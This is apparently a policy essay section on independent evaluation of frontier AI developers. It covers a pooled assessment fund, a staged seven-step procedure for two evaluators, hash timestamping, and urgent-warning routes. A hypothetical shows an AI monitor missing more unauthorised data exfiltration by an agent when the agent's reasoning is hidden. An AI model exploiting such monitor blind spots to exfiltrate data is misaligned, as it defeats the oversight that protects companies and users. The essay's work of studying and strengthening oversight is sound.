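A developer that pays two evaluators has little reason to pay them for extra days spent looking for its contradictions. Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund to which each leading company would contribute, for instance, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that this would be between $10 million and $50 million per company. The fund would select and pay the assessors, so a company could not reward a lenient one with another contract.

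A level 2 audit costs roughly $1 million, so even the smallest contribution would pay for about ten. The fund could also make staged sharing a condition of payment and pay for the time that sharing takes. Koivula and Tlaie do not propose this, but it would fit their plan, which already includes a protected channel for assessors to report interference.

An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, partly to reduce the competition-law risk of rivals pooling money. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the first money. Contributions would be voluntary unless a law required them, so a company could stop contributing after a harsh report. An evaluator that offends one developer today can still work for another, but offending a dominant fund might lose it nearly all its income. Publishing the reasons for each selection and having more than one source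 of money would reduce that danger.

Philanthropy is the main alternative at present. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to CNBC, so the best-known evaluators may not be limited by money. A fund would matter more to smaller evaluators. California's panel proposed a surcharge on audit fees, but the money would go to a public computing programme, not to auditors.

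### A staged procedure

The following procedure combines existing proposals with inferences from the experiments and cases described earlier. It assumes two evaluators but would work much the same way with three or four.

1. **Agree on scope and conflicts.** Before testing begins, the developer and both evaluators sign one short agreement. It names the model version, the risks each evaluator will examine, the date of the exchange and who may receive what. Each evaluator declares its financial and personal ties. Brundage and colleagues already recommend standard terms and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and Project Orbis has its letter of consent. The evaluators also choose at random a small part of the work that both will do, so that they can estimate what both have missed. That addition is an inference from capture–recapture.

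2. **Log what the developer tells each evaluator.** Each evaluator keeps a dated list of the documents, data, model versions and answers it receives. It also records its exact questions and any requests the developer refuses. The developer confirms each entry within a day or two, so that it cannot easily dispute the wording later. This step is an inference from the missing transcripts at OpenAI and from the chronological lists that American rating agencies keep.

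3. **Record findings separately, with a timestamp.** Each evaluator writes down its results, methods and uncertainty, a provisional conclusion, and anything it thinks only it has seen. It does this before it sees the other's findings and, where possible, before it sees the developer's own scores. The international network of institutes has recommended registering plans in advance, and the experiments on group judgment support recording estimates too.

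4. **Exchange evidence before conclusions.** The evaluators first swap counts, methods and transcripts, and each writes questions about the other's work. Only then do they reveal their conclusions. Sharing conclusions comes from the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, while the order is an inference from the experiments on cascades.

5. **Compare the logs.** The evaluators look for material that only one of them received, for conflicting answers, and for requests that the developer refused to both. They send their questions to the developer together, and it answers both in writing. Joint questions come from Project Orbis. The comparison itself is an inference, since no evaluators have published one.

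6. **Retest important disagreements.** If a difference could change a conclusion, the evaluators agree on a test that would explain it and write down what each possible result would mean before they run it. They also run a new test when their findings suggest a danger in combination. The closest precedent is the debugging of Singapore's mathematics score.

7. **Publish separate opinions and a joint list of differences.** Each evaluator gives its original conclusion, its final one and the reason for any change. The list shows what they disagreed about, what they retested and what remains unsettled. The developer can correct factual errors and request narrow redactions by a fixed date. Separate opinions and the correction of errors have precedents, while the list is an inference.

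The host can timestamp a file in step 3 without seeing it. Each evaluator can run its file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code that changes if even one comma in the file changes. The evaluator sends the host only the code, and the host records when it arrived. When the evaluators later exchange their files, anyone with a copy can run the same function and compare the result with the recorded code to check that nobody has altered the file.

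A short file would need a long random number added to it. Otherwise, if the file contained only "safe" or "unsafe", the host could calculate both codes and see which one matched. The method cannot show that an evaluator worked alone, because two evaluators could talk before either one recorded anything.

SB 813 has a good rule for the redactions in step 7. A verification organisation that redacts a document it gives the state must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The evaluators could apply the same rule to their opinions. They should also state which changes to the model would make an opinion out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold.

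#### A fast route for urgent dangers

If a model is attacking real computers, or a planned release could cause serious harm within days, an evaluator should warn the developer's safety staff and the other evaluator at the same time. The evaluator should describe the evidence and ask for a reply within 24 hours. If the developer does not act, the evaluator should be free to warn a government agency that can intervene.

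Existing deadlines for reporting incidents apply to developers. SB 53 gives them 15 days for most critical safety incidents and 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's panel wants to cut the 15 days to 48 hours, and the EU Code allows two days for incidents that affect critical infrastructure. SB 53 also provides a channel for the public to report incidents. An evaluator could use it but might break its contract by doing so. The agreement in step 1 should therefore explicitly permit urgent warnings, and a safe harbour would give evaluators further protection.

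A warning also reduces the other evaluator's independence, but usually only in part. Unless people are in immediate danger, that evaluator can record its findings so far before opening the details. Readers can then tell which of its results came before the warning. This step is an inference, because the published accounts of joint evaluations describe no such rule.

### A hypothetical case: a monitor that misses more than it should

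A developer wants to release an AI agent that can work with companies' files. A second AI model, the monitor, watches the agent and raises an alarm if it tries to send data somewhere without permission. The developer claims that the monitor catches at least 95% of such attempts. Evaluators A and B have 20 business days to test that claim:

| Business days | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Agree on scope and declare conflicts |
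| 2–10 | Test separately and log what the developer tells them |
| 11 | Record their findings |
| 12–13 | Exchange evidence, then conclusions |
| 14 | Compare logs and question the developer |
| 15–17 | Retest |
| 18–20 | Write their opinions, settle corrections and redactions, and publish |

On day 6, B notices that a faulty setting has let the agent reach a real server outside the test. B uses the fast route, and the developer closes the connection that afternoon. A records its results so far before reading the details, then checks its own set-up for the same fault. The rest of the evaluation continues.

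By day 11, A has staged 100 attempts to send data out, and the monitor has caught 96. B has staged 100 different attempts, and the monitor has caught 78. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would very rarely occur by chance. A has provisionally concluded that the developer's claim is true, while B has provisionally concluded that it is false.

The transcripts show that the monitor could read the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions in A's tests, but only its actions in B's, which may explain the difference. According to the logs, this happened because the developer had given B a version with a privacy setting that hides the reasoning. The developer had told A that the monitor reads the agent's reasoning, but hadn't told B that the privacy setting affects the monitor. Each evaluator had therefore received accurate but incomplete information.

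They ask the developer how many customers will use the privacy setting, and it tells both that the setting will apply to about 30% of the agent's work. They still do not know whether the setting explains the whole gap, because B's attempts may also have been harder to catch. Each evaluator therefore repeats its tests with the other's setting:

| Share of attempts caught | Monitor can read the reasoning | Monitor sees only actions |
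|---|---|---|
| A's attempts | 96% | 84% |
| B's attempts | 92% | 78% |

Hiding the reasoning lowers the monitor's catch rate by 12 to 14 percentage points. The monitor also caught B's attempts less often, by 4 to 6 points. If they weight both sets of attempts equally, the monitor catches 94% with the reasoning visible and 81% without it. With the privacy setting on for 30% of the work, it catches about 90% overall (0.7 × 94 + 0.3 × 81), so it misses about one attempt in ten, twice as many as the developer claimed.

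A and B now agree on the figures but not on what should happen. A thinks the release can go ahead if customers who use the privacy setting cannot give the agent access to their most sensitive files. B wants the developer to improve the monitor first. They publish separate opinions, and their list of differences shows that they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A joint report might have hidden that disagreement in a vague compromise.

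Without the exchange, readers would have seen one evaluator report 96% and another 78%. Their average, 87%, is fairly close to the right answer by luck, but the developer would not have learned from it what to fix.

### Where the procedure could fail

#### Delay before release

The evaluators in this example have 20 business days, but Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. If A and B had that little notice and followed the timetable above, the model would be released before they exchanged anything.

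The evaluators could shorten the procedure by testing for five days and using a sixth day to record their findings and exchange counts, transcripts and logs. This would probably still reveal the gap and the privacy setting, but they would have to publish provisional opinions and retest after the release. If they don't have time for both, it is better to postpone the retest than to skip the separate records, because nobody can reconstruct an independent finding after the exchange. A developer could also give evaluators access earlier, though it might then change the model before release, making some of their results outdated.

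If the model is useful and turns out to be safe, the delay will have kept people from benefiting from it sooner. It would make sense to reserve the full procedure for the most serious risks and for large changes in ability, and to use a one-day exchange for minor updates.

#### A developer's veto

The developer could refuse to let the evaluators exchange findings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". A consortium or a temporary host could do little about a refusal. An oversight body could forbid its accredited evaluators to sign contracts without an exchange clause, but the developer might then hire someone without accreditation. The clause would be hard to avoid only if a law required developers to use accredited evaluators, as California's panel has come close to recommending.

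A narrower veto could do almost as much damage. Suppose the developer allows the exchange but calls the 30% figure a commercial secret. The evaluators could still publish both detection rates and explain that the overall rate depends on a figure they may not reveal. Readers could still tell that the 95% claim is false whatever that figure is, because the monitor caught only 94% even in the better setting. But if the developer could also redact the two rates, readers would have only its own claim.

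#### Pressure to agree

A developer preparing a launch would prefer one reassuring figure to two opinions and a list of disputes, and evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to give it one. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

The timestamps let readers see how far each evaluator changed its estimate. If B had gone from 78% to 95% without a new test, it would have to explain why. But timestamps cannot reveal whether an evaluator softened its findings before recording them, and they might even encourage this, since a cautious evaluator may prefer a first estimate that it will not have to defend. Evaluators whose income does not depend on the developer would be under less pressure to soften their findings, which is one reason to combine the procedure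 with pooled funding or state assignment.

Evaluators can also come to agree honestly. A and B were right to converge on 90%, because the retest explained most of the difference between their figures. The host should therefore ask evaluators why they changed their minds and not treat every change as suspicious.

#### A small pool of evaluators

The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom promotes independent verification. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each released four major models a year, and two teams of five people spent four weeks on each model, the work would take 960 person-weeks, or about 21 people working all year.

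The total looks manageable, but the work would arrive unevenly. If three companies released models in the same month, the evaluators would need 30 people at once, some of them specialists in biology or cybersecurity. The time each team needs to prepare and develop new tests would add to the total, as would the rule Koivula and Tlaie suggest, under which evaluators would move to another company after a set period.

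A small pool of evaluators also makes it harder to find two that think differently. It may discourage criticism too, since an evaluator that finds fault with a colleague's work may later need that colleague's approval. When no suitable second organisation is available, a developer could bring in a government institute or a specialist from another field, such as a bank's security team, for the part of the work that both evaluators do.
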